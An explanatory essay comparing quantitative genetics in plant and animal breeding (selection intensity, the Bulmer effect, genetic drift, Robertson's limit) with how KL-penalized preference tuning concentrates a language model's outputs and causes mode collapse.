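# What plant and animal breeding teach about diversity loss in preference-tuned language models

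## What breeders select and what preference tuning optimizes

Selective breeding means choosing which animals or plants become parents so that the next generation has more of a wanted trait. Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which developers make preferred answers more likely. Both processes favor some of the variation they start with, and both can reduce it. Breeders care about this loss because the next round of selection can act only on the variation that remains. Users of a language model notice it when they ask for ten story ideas and get versions of the same idea.

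A *preference signal* is whatever scores the candidates to determine which are favored. It may be a judge at a dog show, a formula for dairy profit, a person rating chatbot answers, or a second model that predicts such ratings.

### One breeding cycle

Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural education site, describes a breeding program as a cycle that begins with a goal. Breeders then record traits, DNA and pedigrees, estimate each candidate's merit as a parent, choose parents and mate them. They pass the improved stock on to farms, then check both the progress made and the genetic diversity kept.

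*Strategies for implementing genomic selection in family-based aquaculture breeding schemes* simulates a fish-farming program with 6,000 animals per generation. The breeders measure the trait on 3,000 of them, estimate how much each of many DNA markers contributes to it, and then predict the merit of the other 3,000 from their DNA alone. Choosing parents by such a prediction is called *genomic selection*. From these 3,000 candidates, the breeders choose the best 50 males and best 50 females and pair them at random. Each pair has 120 offspring, which brings the population back to 6,000. If half the candidates are male, each parent is in the top thirtieth of its sex. *Selection intensity* is how far the chosen parents' average score is above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores, choosing the top thirtieth gives an intensity of about 2.2.

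The score can be explicit. American dairy farmers rank bulls on lifetime net merit, a dollar figure. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) computes it by multiplying what a bull is expected to pass on in each trait by that trait's economic value, then adding the results. One example bull is expected to pass on 114 extra pounds of butterfat at $5.01 a pound, worth $571, and 70 extra pounds of protein at $3.33 a pound, worth $233. The other traits bring his total to $1,171. Butterfat carries 31.8% of the emphasis and protein 13%, while body size carries −11% because bigger cows eat more.

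The minus sign on size is fairly recent. Breeders favored large cows for many years, until research showed that the feed cost more than the size was worth. The list of traits has also grown. VanRaden's *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (2004) traces it from yield traits in 1971 through the addition of udder health and productive life in 1994, conformation in 2000, and fertility and calving ease in 2003. A breed that had lost all its variation in size could not have responded when breeders began selecting for smaller cows.

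### The genetic vocabulary

One example can explain most of the breeders' terms. *Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection* uses a milk trait with a standard deviation of 700 kg and a heritability of 0.25. The total variance is 700², or 490,000 kg². A heritability of 0.25 means that a quarter of this, 122,500 kg², is *additive genetic variance*, the part that parents pass on predictably and that selection can act on. Its square root, the additive genetic standard deviation, is 350 kg.

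*Heritability* is the ratio of the two variances. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, notes that many people misunderstand it. A heritability of 0.25 for milk yield describes the differences among cows in one population under one set of conditions, and does not mean that a quarter of a cow's milk comes from her genes. Heritability matters to breeders because, in the breeder's equation, it determines how much of the parents' superiority reappears in their offspring.

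An animal's *breeding value* is its merit as a parent, measured by the expected performance of its offspring. A parent supplies only half of its offspring's genes, so breeders double the offspring's advantage. For example, a bull whose daughters from average cows give 200 kg more milk than average has a breeding value of +400 kg.

Full siblings differ because each sperm or egg carries a random half of the parent's genes. The resulting variance, called *segregation variance*, is half of the additive variance when there is no inbreeding. In the milk example, the breeding values of full sisters therefore vary around their parents' average with a standard deviation of about 250 kg.

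The other half of the genetic variance lies between families, and selection reduces it immediately. If every parent is a high yielder, the parents are similar in merit, and so their families have similar averages. Geneticists call this the *Bulmer effect*. It is a quick, bounded and largely reversible fall in genetic variance, without loss of gene variants. For example, one selected cow may yield well because of a good variant of one gene, and another because of a good variant of a different gene. Both variants are still in the herd, so most of the variance returns after a few generations of random mating.

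*Genetic drift*, the random change in how common gene variants are, is harder to undo because it can eliminate variants. It happens because each generation descends from a finite number of parents. If one parent carries the only copy of a variant and has two offspring, the chance that neither inherits it is one in four. The *effective population size* is the size of an idealized population that would lose diversity equally fast. A herd of one bull and 100 cows has an effective size of about four, since half of every calf's genes come from the same bull. The *inbreeding rate* is the rise per generation in the chance that an individual's two copies of a gene come from one ancestor. It is roughly one divided by twice the effective size, which gives 12.5 percentage points a generation for that herd and one point for an effective size of 50.

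### One tuning run

A *base model* is a language model after pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It may well follow a question with three more questions, as a web page might. Developers first correct this by supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it answers that way.

The next stage is preference tuning. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which replaces a hand-built reward with one learned from people's judgments (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). As *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes, people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict those rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn more reward. Under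 the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. During training, the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes those that score higher than expected a little more likely.

Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. Developers train the language model on ranked pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This method and training with a reward model both count as *preference tuning*.

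Either way, developers usually hold the model near a fixed starting point, the *reference model*, which is often a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The tuned model's target is

expected reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference),

where the *KL penalty* is a cost on how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved and β sets how heavy that cost is. For each possible answer one takes the tuned probability times the logarithm of (tuned probability ÷ reference probability), and adds these up. Suppose the reference model splits a prompt evenly between two answers. A tuned model that still splits them evenly pays nothing, while one that gives 90% to the first answer has a KL of about 0.37. Direct preference optimization has the same trade-off inside its training formula.

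### What corresponds to what

| Breeding | Preference tuning | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Preference signal: judge or selection index | Preference signal: rater or reward model | Close |
| Fitness: how many offspring a candidate leaves | Reward: how strongly training favors an answer | Close, and exact for some algorithms |
| Population | Output distribution for a prompt | Loose: probabilities, with no individuals |
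| Generation | Training round | Loose: many small changes to one model |
| Parent | Sampled answer | Loose: an answer has no offspring |
| Mating and reshuffling of genes | Nothing in an ordinary tuning run | Missing |

The fitness row has a mathematical basis. In the replicator equation, a standard description of selection, a type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the type's fitness advantage over the average. If an answer has a share of 20% and earns a reward of 1 while the average is 0.5, its share initially grows at 10 percentage points per unit of time. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) derives this equation for a model that earns reward by agreeing with its own other answers and is trained with an algorithm called natural policy gradient. Smoothing the output probabilities adds a term with the same form as the one biologists use for mutation. The match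 depends on the algorithm, because ordinary policy gradient weights the answers differently.

Drift also has a partial counterpart. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) covers GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. In its idealized analysis, the ratio between two equally correct answers stays the same on average, but chance differences in which answers land in a small training batch can shift it, and nothing pulls it back. Batch size here corresponds to the finite population size in breeding.

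The comparison is weakest in the parent row. A bull passes half his genes to each calf, whereas a sampled answer passes on nothing and only slightly changes the numerical weights that the model uses to answer every prompt. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those weights, does not choose among a pool of rival models. If a tuning run involves selection, it acts on the probabilities of answers, and the weights change as a consequence.

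The comparison with biology fits better when the unit is a whole model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions under which the standard equations of population genetics describe competing lines of models. Among them, each model must stay fixed while in use, its successors must inherit its internal representations apart from random changes, and its success must not depend on which other models are around. The match fails if developers change the objective partway. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), which also treats whole models as the unit, compares immigration to adding fresh real data in each generation, recombination to merging models, and selection to filtering by a verifier. So the "generation" row fits a series of models that learn from one another much better than it fits a single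 tuning run.

### Measuring output diversity

*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers differ. The oldest measures count words. Distinct-2, for example, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so the score is 0.75. Distinct-2 takes little compute, but it falls as texts get longer, and it counts a paraphrase as new text.

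Sentence embeddings address the paraphrase problem. An embedding model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" share almost no words, but a good embedding places them close together. Researchers then measure diversity as the average distance over all pairs of answers. This average hides how the answers are grouped, because answers in two tight clusters can score the same as answers spread evenly.

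A third approach is to sort answers into kinds and compute an effective number of kinds, commonly one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four kinds with equal shares give 4, but if one kind has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is about 1.9. Geneticists apply the same formula to gene variants, so this is the easiest measure to use in both fields. It is harder to apply to answers than to gene variants, which either match or don't, because one must first decide which answers count as the same kind.

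### Kinds of diversity

A breeder who reports that "diversity" held steady could mean diversity in the selected trait, in the rest of the genome, or between lines. Variance in the selected trait may fall through the Bulmer effect while every gene variant survives. Variety in the rest of the genome may shrink while the trait still varies, for instance when all the best bulls share a grandfather. Variation lost within lines may also survive between them. If one flock carries only variant A of a gene and another only variant B, neither flock varies at that gene, but crossing them brings the variation back.

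The simplest kind of diversity in a language model is variation among its answers to the same prompt. A model has very little of it if a user asks a hundred times for a café name and gets "The Daily Grind" ninety times. This is *mode collapse*, the concentration of output probability on a few of the acceptable answers. Diversity across prompts is separate, since a model may vary its content from one request to the next and still give every reply the same layout and tone. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of tuned models that steer poems toward rhyme even when the user wanted none. According to the essay, the problem persists because the default answer improves, while the loss shows only across many outputs.

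Diversity between models resembles the differences between breeding lines. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it in groups of five models tuned from one base model, Qwen3. It uses the Vendi Score, an effective number that allows for partial similarity and runs here from 1 (all five alike) to 5 (all five distinct). Five models tuned independently scored 1.04. When training also pushed the five apart, they scored 1.85, and a classifier could tell which of them had written a solution 82% of the time, against 41% for the independent group and 20% by chance. The models' accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.3%. The score compares each model's average style, so it does not measure how varied any one model's answers are.

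The comparison with breeding fits the remaining kinds of variety less well. Variety across prompts is a little like the rest of the genome, because tuning on some requests changes the answers to others, but nobody can map prompts onto genes.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

Computer scientists borrowed from breeders long before chatbots. *The Science of Breeding and its application to the Breeder Genetic Algorithm(BGA)*, by Poonawala, reviews a 1993 paper by Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen, who modeled an optimization method on how human breeders select.

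Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, has argued from natural selection that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replied that animal breeding is a better analogy because people deliberately shape machine learning. He thought that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely turn out friendly, at least within the present range of human behavior.

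A 2026 LessWrong post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, argues that breeders control the environment as well as the choice of parents, much as developers choose the training text and the reward, and that dogs have turned out fairly friendly to people. It also acknowledges that a breeder has to wait for a lucky variant to turn up, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. One objection is that breeding controls only the traits somebody is watching. But this whole argument is about alignment, meaning whether trained systems behave as their makers intend. By that standard, a kennel of uniformly friendly dogs would count as a success, so the argument leaves open what happens to variety.

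Inbreeding, by contrast, entered the discussion as a metaphor for lost variety. In February 2023 the academic Jathan Sadowski coined "Habsburg AI" for a system so heavily trained on the output of other AIs that it becomes an "inbred mutant", as Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* (2026) recounts. The term describes *model collapse*, the loss of rare content when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. An unusual phrase that one model seldom produces may be missing from the next one's training text. The Habsburgs married uncles to nieces to keep territory in the family, and nobody ranked them on a score. Their case illustrates inbreeding in a small closed population, but it lacks the signal that preference tuning uses to select preferred outputs.

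## Theory: how selection uses up genetic variance

Selection reduces genetic variance through the Bulmer effect and genetic drift, and also by pushing favored variants toward *fixation*, the point at which no alternatives remain in the population. How much variance each of the three removes depends on how strictly the breeder selects, how many parents there are and how many genes affect the trait.

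### The breeder's equation

In a hypothetical flock of meat chickens, weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 g and a heritability of 0.4. If the breeder keeps the heaviest 20% of each sex as parents, the selection intensity is 1.40, so the parents average 1.40 × 200 = 280 g above the flock mean. This difference is called the *selection differential*.

Only part of the lead is genetic, since some heavy birds simply ate well. With a heritability of 0.4, the parents' breeding values average 0.4 × 280 = 112 g above the flock's. Each chick gets half of its father's breeding value and half of its mother's, on average, so the chicks should also be 112 g above the old mean. In general,

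response = heritability × selection differential.

In *The infinitesimal model*, Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2017) trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in the 1870s that the offspring of unusually heavy or light sweet pea seeds were closer to the average weight than their parents. The animal breeder Jay Lush wrote the equation in its modern form in 1937.

Breeders who select on a predicted breeding value calculate the response in an equivalent way, as selection intensity × accuracy × additive genetic standard deviation. Accuracy is the correlation between the score used for selection and the true breeding value. When that score is the bird's own weight, accuracy is the square root of heritability, here 0.63, and the response is again about 112 g (1.40 × 0.63 × 126 g).

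Either form covers one generation. The next response depends on how much additive variance is left.

### The Bulmer effect

Keeping only the birds above a cut-off reduces the variance of their scores by a fraction

k = i(i − x),

where i is the selection intensity and x is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the mean. For the best 20%, x is 0.84 and k is 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.84), or about 0.78. The parents' weights therefore have only 22% of the flock's variance. Their breeding values remain more varied than that, because weight is an imperfect guide to them. The variance of breeding values falls by k times the heritability, which is 31%.

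The flock starts with an additive variance of 16,000 g², and the parents have about 11,000 g². After random mating, half of the parents' variance, 5,500 g², appears as differences between families. Segregation still adds 8,000 g² within families, because the reshuffling of a parent's genes does not depend on its weight. The chicks' total variance is 13,500 g², or 84% of the original.

In the next round heritability is a little lower, so selection removes less, while segregation again adds 8,000 g². The variance soon stops falling.

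| Round of selection | Additive variance before selection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 112 g |
| 2 | 84% | 98 g |
| 3 | 80% | 94 g |
| 4 | 79% | 93 g |
| Later rounds | 79% | 92 g |

The variance falls because selection changes how gene variants are combined. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates this with two genes and four equally common types: carriers of both good variants, of only the first, of only the second, and of neither. Suppose carrying both raises the number of offspring by half and carrying neither cuts it by half. The share with both rises from 25% to 37.5%. Each good variant now has a frequency of 62.5%, so if the two were independent, 39% would carry both. A good variant of one gene has therefore become slightly more likely to occur with a poor variant of the other, and their effects partly cancel. Each association is tiny, but they add up because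 a trait with thousands of genes has millions of gene pairs.

Random mating breaks up these associations, by half in each generation if the genes are on different chromosomes. If the chicken breeder stops selecting, the variance rises from 79% of the original to 89%, then 95%, then 97%. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, extended the theory to genes on the same chromosome, which mating separates more slowly.

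How much the Bulmer effect reduces response depends on the kind of score. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, calculated the loss when breeders keep the best 5%. With selection on an animal's own performance, the response eventually falls by 7% at a heritability of 0.10, 14% at 0.25, and 21% at 0.50. With genomic selection it falls by 27%, however accurate the scores are. Breeders can read DNA markers almost without error, so selection acts at full strength on whatever part of an animal's merit the markers predict.

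In one case, the accuracy of genomic scores drops from 0.5 to 0.39 because the variance of the scores falls by 46%, while the additive variance falls by only about 12%. Most of the genetic variation remains, but the scores capture a smaller share of it.

The effect also appears in farm records. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* reports a loss of about 13% of genetic variance among female Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep, in a dataset of 1.8 million milk records.

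### Genetic drift

The Bulmer effect would occur even in an infinitely large flock, whereas drift depends on the number of parents. If a population has Nm male and Nf female parents, its effective size is

Ne = 4NmNf / (Nm + Nf).

The formula follows because half of all genes come from males and half from females. For two gene copies drawn at random from different offspring, the chance that both came from males is 1/4. If both did, the chance that they came from the same male is 1/Nm, so the chance that they share a male parent is 1/(4Nm). The corresponding chance for females is 1/(4Nf), and the sum of the two is 1/Ne.

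A population with 10 sires and 10,000 dams has an effective size of about 40. Another 10,000 dams would make almost no difference, but another 10 sires would raise it to about 80.

In a population with an effective size (Ne) of 40, the inbreeding rate is 1/(2Ne), or 1.25% per generation. Drift reduces the additive variance at the same rate, leaving 78% of it after 20 generations and 53% after 50. Only mutation or a cross with another population can bring a lost variant back.

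The formula assumes that parents of the same sex have equal chances of leaving offspring, and selection violates this assumption. Hill, in *Impact of selection on effective population size*, describes how the geneticist Alan Robertson addressed the problem in 1961. Relatives resemble each other, so breeders who select an animal tend to select its relatives too. Their descendants inherit part of the advantage, so a good family's share of the population can keep growing for several generations.

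Robertson assumed that half of the advantage carried over each generation. Hill found in simulations that this assumption overestimated the effect on inbreeding when animals were selected on their own performance. Wray and Thompson explained in 1990 that less than half carries over because the descendants of selected animals compete against others that have also improved. They calculated that selection on own performance could still raise the inbreeding rate by about 75%.

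### Scores that borrow from relatives

A bull gives no milk, so breeders long judged young bulls by the records of their mothers, sisters and other relatives. The standard method is best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP, which combines an animal's own records with those of its relatives and weights each record by how informative it is. Hill notes that, without DNA data, all full brothers get the same predicted breeding value for a trait like milk yield. A breeder who strictly follows the ranking will take all the brothers from the top family before any from the next.

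The problem is worst when heritability is low. An animal's own record is then a poor guide to its genes, so BLUP gives more weight to its relatives' records.

*Comparison of pooled semen insemination and single colony insemination*, a simulation of honeybee breeding, suggests that BLUP increases inbreeding because of how it scores relatives, rather than because of accuracy itself. Inbreeding rose by 0.11% per generation when parents were random, by 0.33% under selection on the colonies' own performance, and by 1.05% under BLUP. But it rose by only 0.38% when the simulated breeders knew every true breeding value, which made their scores perfectly accurate. BLUP blurs some of the differences between sisters' true breeding values, and an error in one relative's record affects the scores of the others.

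DNA markers distinguish between full siblings, so genomic scores reduce the problem. For a line of laying hens, *Genomic prediction of survival time in a population of brown laying hens* predicted an inbreeding rate of 1.86% a year with family-based scores and 0.88% with genomic ones. Part of the difference comes from the Bulmer effect. Strong selection on genomic scores makes families more alike in predicted merit, so breeders choose more of the parents for differences within families. Both predictions assume no limit on choosing relatives, though many modern programs set one.

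### Fixation and the infinitesimal model

A breeding line can lose a variant by chance even when selection favors it. Suppose a variant makes up 10% of the copies of a gene in a line of chickens, and birds with two copies weigh 20 g more than birds with none. If the line has an effective size of 40 and the breeder keeps the best 20%, the standard formula gives the variant a 67% chance of fixation. For a variant worth only 2 g, the chance is 16%, not far above the 10% for a variant with no effect. Drift therefore eliminates most of the small improvements. With an effective size of 400, the 2 g variant's chance would rise to 67%.

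Fixation uses up variance more slowly when more genes affect the trait. If the chickens' weight depends on ten equally important genes, each with a good variant at a frequency of 50%, then each good variant must rise to about 60% to produce the first response of 112 g. This reduces the additive variance by 4%. With a thousand such genes, each good variant needs to rise only to about 51% to produce the same response, and the variance falls by just 0.04%.

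The *infinitesimal model* takes this to its limit by assuming infinitely many unlinked genes, each with an infinitesimally small effect. Selection then changes the average without noticeably changing the frequency of any one variant. Barton and colleagues define the model as one in which the genetic values of a family's offspring follow a bell curve around the parents' average, and the width of that curve does not depend on the parents' own values. They proved that, with M genes, the error in this description is of order 1/√M. Galton had noticed the same pattern in his sweet peas, where the offspring of small seeds varied as much as the offspring of large ones.

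The model predicts a long-lasting response because only the Bulmer effect and drift reduce genetic variance. The Bulmer effect levels off after a few generations, and drift is slow unless the population is very small. Reshuffling also keeps producing combinations of variants that no animal in the original population had. The average can therefore move far outside the original range, as it has in several long-running selection experiments.

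No real trait depends on infinitely many genes, and the effect of assuming so grows with time. *Comparison of infinitesimal and finite locus models for long-term breeding simulations* (Plate, Bernstein and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 years of honeybee breeding. For the first 20 years, it hardly mattered whether the trait depended on 200 genes, 400 genes or infinitely many. By the end, the infinitesimal version had lost 33–49% of its genetic variance, while the finite versions had lost 76–92% and achieved only about 60% as much gain. The simulations did not include new mutations, so the finite versions are somewhat pessimistic.

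Evidence from real populations supports the model more strongly. Hill reports that the model fitted one mouse experiment excellently, even though body fatness changed fourfold, but fitted another, on food intake, rather poorly. He also compared responses to selection at generation 50 across many experiments, and an infinitesimal model that included mutation fitted them almost as well as models with more realistic genes.

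### Robertson's limit

Robertson used this reasoning in 1960 to work out how far selection could go. If drift is the only thing that reduces the variance, each generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2Ne) of it, and the response shrinks in proportion. Adding up all the responses gives

R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Ne)) + (1 − 1/(2Ne))² + …] = 2Ne × R₁,

where R₁ is the first generation's response. With an effective size of 40, the total is 80 times the first response, and half of it arrives within about 55 generations. Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, says that the result fits observations remarkably well.

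The figure is best treated as a ceiling. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, list the assumptions: the effects of different genes add up, the genes are unlinked, each has a small effect, and no new mutations occur. The effects must be small enough for drift to matter more than selection at each gene. Otherwise selection fixes nearly all the good variants, so a larger population adds little.

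One example assumes 200 genes, a heritability of 0.36, a selection intensity of 1.67 and an effective population size of 50. Selection fixes essentially all the useful variants after a total response of about 8 standard deviations, whereas Robertson's formula gives an upper limit of 60 standard deviations.

The limit also implies a trade-off between short-term and long-term gain. Suppose the chicken breeder can raise 200 birds per generation and the effective size equals the number of parents. Keeping the best 10 birds gives a first response of 165 g, but the limit is only 20 times that, or 3.3 kg. Keeping the best 100 gives a first response of 64 g and a limit 200 times that, or 12.8 kg. In theory, keeping half of the birds gives the highest limit, though few breeders can wait long enough to reach it.

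Over a fixed period, moderate selection produces the most gain. *Long-Term Evaluation of Breeding Scheme Alternatives for Endangered Honeybee Subspecies* found that total gain after 100 simulated years was highest at an intermediate inbreeding rate in every simulation. The strongest selection produced the most gain in the early years, but it used up too much genetic variance to stay ahead.

Drift can cause more of the permanent loss than the direct effect of selection on favored variants. *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations* separated the two in a simulation that introduced BLUP selection at generation 10. By generation 20, the variance calculated from gene frequencies alone, which leaves out the Bulmer effect, had fallen from 0.28 to 0.22. Inbreeding accounted for 0.045 of the loss and selection for the other 0.015.

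### New mutation

Mutation keeps adding variants, but slowly. Hill estimates that each generation it adds genetic variance equal to about 0.1% of the non-genetic variance, with surprisingly little difference between traits and species. At that rate, rebuilding a typical heritability from zero would take hundreds of generations.

Population size determines how much of this new variance accumulates. If selection did not act on the new variants, the additive variance would settle at 2Ne times the amount mutation adds per generation, where Ne is the effective population size. An Ne of 250 would then maintain a heritability of one-third, and an Ne of 40 about 7%. Real populations do not follow this rule closely, partly because many mutations are harmful.

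Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, calculated how new mutations affect the response to selection in a breeding program. They make little difference for the first 20 generations or so, because each begins as a single copy and most disappear by chance. After that they can contribute enough to prevent a plateau. The steady response they eventually support is proportional to the effective population size, so a small population gains less from new mutations as well as losing its original variants faster. For the chickens, with an effective size of 40, the steady response would be roughly 15 g per generation, compared with 112 g at the start.

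### Selecting on a noisy score

Selection on a noisy score uses up less variance in the short run. If the heritability of the chickens' weight were 0.1 instead of 0.4, one round of selection would leave 96% of the additive variance instead of 84%. But the response would be only 28 g with the same number of parents, so each gram of progress would come with about four times as much drift.

According to the breeder's equation, stronger selection gives a larger response in the next generation even when the score is noisy. Over many generations, stronger selection can instead give a smaller response. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each offspring inherits its parent's merit, plus or minus a random mutation. Each offspring's score is its merit plus random noise. Only the highest-scoring candidates reproduce,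 and the cycle repeats. The breeder's equation takes the genetic variance as given, but in this model it depends on the balance between mutation and selection.

Selecting fewer parents speeds up a population's improvement until their number falls to a threshold, below which stronger selection slows it. The threshold depends on the noise. When the noise has three times the standard deviation of the mutations, the theoretical threshold is the square root of the population size, or about 316 parents in a population of 100,000. This figure is approximate because the theory is exact only for extremely large populations.

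Past the threshold, the score needed to reproduce is higher than any candidate's true merit, so every parent must have scored above its true merit by luck. The few candidates with the highest merit usually have ordinary luck, so they are not selected and their genes are lost. A less strict cut-off selects them along with the lucky ones. The paper calls this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

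Diversity also collapses. Talyigás and colleagues measure it by how many generations back two random individuals share an ancestor. When luck dominates and the noise is three times as large as the mutations, that is only about three generations, and a larger population hardly changes the number.

Making the score less noisy can either lower or raise diversity. When luck dominates selection, reducing the noise speeds up progress but lowers diversity further, until diversity reaches a minimum near the threshold. Once selection reliably picks the best candidates, reducing the noise increases both diversity and the speed of progress. If the noise is smaller than the mutations, luck no longer dominates at any selection strength, and the strictest selection gives the fastest progress.

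The main model has no mating, so it lacks the reshuffling of genes that renews variance in a flock of chickens. A version with sexual reproduction has the same two regimes, although some details differ.

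## Theory: how preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Preference tuning with a KL penalty has a fixed end point, which a breeding program lacks because each generation's response depends on the variance left by the one before. For a given reward, reference model and penalty weight β, a single set of output probabilities achieves the best trade-off between reward and penalty, and training moves the model toward it. One can therefore calculate much of the narrowing before training.

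### The optimum of KL-penalized training

Raising an answer's probability earns more of its reward, but the penalty grows as the answer rises above its reference probability. At the best set of probabilities, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That is true only if

reward − β × log(tuned probability ÷ reference probability)

has the same value for every answer. Solving for the tuned probability gives

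tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for this reading, and warns that the standard reinforcement learning objective leads to "distribution collapse". With no penalty and a single top-scoring answer, the best a model can do is to give that answer every time.

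For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves

tuned ratio = reference ratio × exp(reward gap ÷ β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out what a perfectly trained model would do. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, that model favors the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a setting GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the ratio is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1.

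Under the usual formula for reward models, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another wins only about 52.5% of comparisons. Raters who are almost evenly split can therefore produce a model that practically always gives the same answer.

When two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β. Suppose the reference model gives good answer A 45% of the time, good answer B 5%, and wrong answers 50%. With a reward of 1 for good answers, 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1, the optimum is about 90% A, 10% B, and less than 0.01% wrong answers. B's share has doubled, but A is still nine times as likely, and lowering β further would not change that ratio.

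A rare answer can become as likely as a common one only by scoring higher. At β = 0.01, an answer that starts out nine times rarer needs a score just 0.022 higher. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common answer scores 0.75 and one about seven times rarer scores 1. At the optimum, the common answer is more likely when β is above 0.13, and the higher-scoring answer is more likely when β is below it.

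### Why no answer disappears completely

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove what looks like the opposite result, that the KL-penalized optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This follows because a positive probability times an exponential is always positive. They conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

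Both results are correct, because one is about whether a probability is zero and the other is about how small it is. In the 22,000-to-1 case, the weaker answer keeps a probability of 0.0045%. A user who asked 100 times would have about a 1 in 220 chance of seeing it. The guarantee of a nonzero probability therefore doesn't prevent mode collapse in the sense that matters to users.

Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best answers as the penalty weight approaches zero. In their experiments, they used a weight of 0.01 for the penalty and another 0.01 for a bonus on varied output. If two outputs start equally likely and differ by one point in expected reward, the better one is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the other at the optimum for those settings.

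A tiny probability is still different from a lost gene variant. A flock of 100 chickens has 200 copies of each gene, so the lowest frequency a variant can have without being lost is 1 in 200. A language model can give an answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, and a new reward could in theory make that answer common again. In practice, reinforcement learning only rewards answers that the model samples. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer this rare would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of samples.

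### The direction of the penalty

The usual KL penalty, called *reverse* KL, weights each answer by the tuned model's probability, while *forward* KL uses the reference model's probability. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL, arguing that it makes a model concentrate on one part of its target distribution and give little probability to the rest. The paper proposes a training method that approximates forward KL.

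GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. A language model is flexible enough that it could match a target with two humps using either reverse or forward KL. The standard illustration shows a difference between them because it fits a single bell curve to that target, and reverse KL places the curve on one hump while forward KL stretches it over both. If the target has nearly all its probability on one answer, a model that matches it accurately will too.

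Changing the direction of the penalty does soften the concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with a forward penalty, the probability outside the best strategy is at most

β × (1 − reference share of the best strategy) ÷ reward gap,

where the gap is between the best strategy and the next best. With two equally likely answers, a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, this limit is 5%. The exact share of the weaker answer is just under that, so the ratio is about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Two equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio.

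### The shape of the reward

When a prompt has many possible answers, it is easier to track one score for each answer, as breeders track weight or milk yield. Suppose the scores of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. How tuning changes the variance then depends on how the reward changes with the score.

If the reward equals the score, the optimum multiplies the bell curve by exp(score ÷ β). The result is another bell curve with the same variance and a mean 1/β higher.

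If developers instead set a pass mark, keeping the best 20% of answers and training the model to reproduce them, the mean score rises by 1.40 standard deviations and the variance falls to 22% of its original value. The variance in weight fell by the same proportion among the chickens chosen as parents. Tuning methods such as STaR and RAFT work roughly this way, filtering a model's own outputs for high reward and then training it on those that pass. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret such filtering as a way to approximate a target distribution that favors high rewards.

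A reward can also have a peak. Raters may dislike answers that are too short or too long, and a preference for typical text would work similarly. Suppose an answer loses half a point at one standard deviation from the ideal and two points at two, with the loss growing as the square of the distance. At β = 0.25, the optimum has only 20% of the original variance, wherever the ideal lies.

| Reward | Rise in mean score | Variance left | KL from reference |
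|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the score, β = 0.71 | 1.40 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Pass mark that keeps the best 20% | 1.40 | 22% | 1.61 |
| Peak at a score of 1.75, β = 0.25 | 1.40 | 20% | 1.38 |

A developer who checked only the mean score could not tell these three models apart. A reward that favors both extremes can even increase the variance. If the reward divided by β is a quarter of the squared score, the variance doubles.

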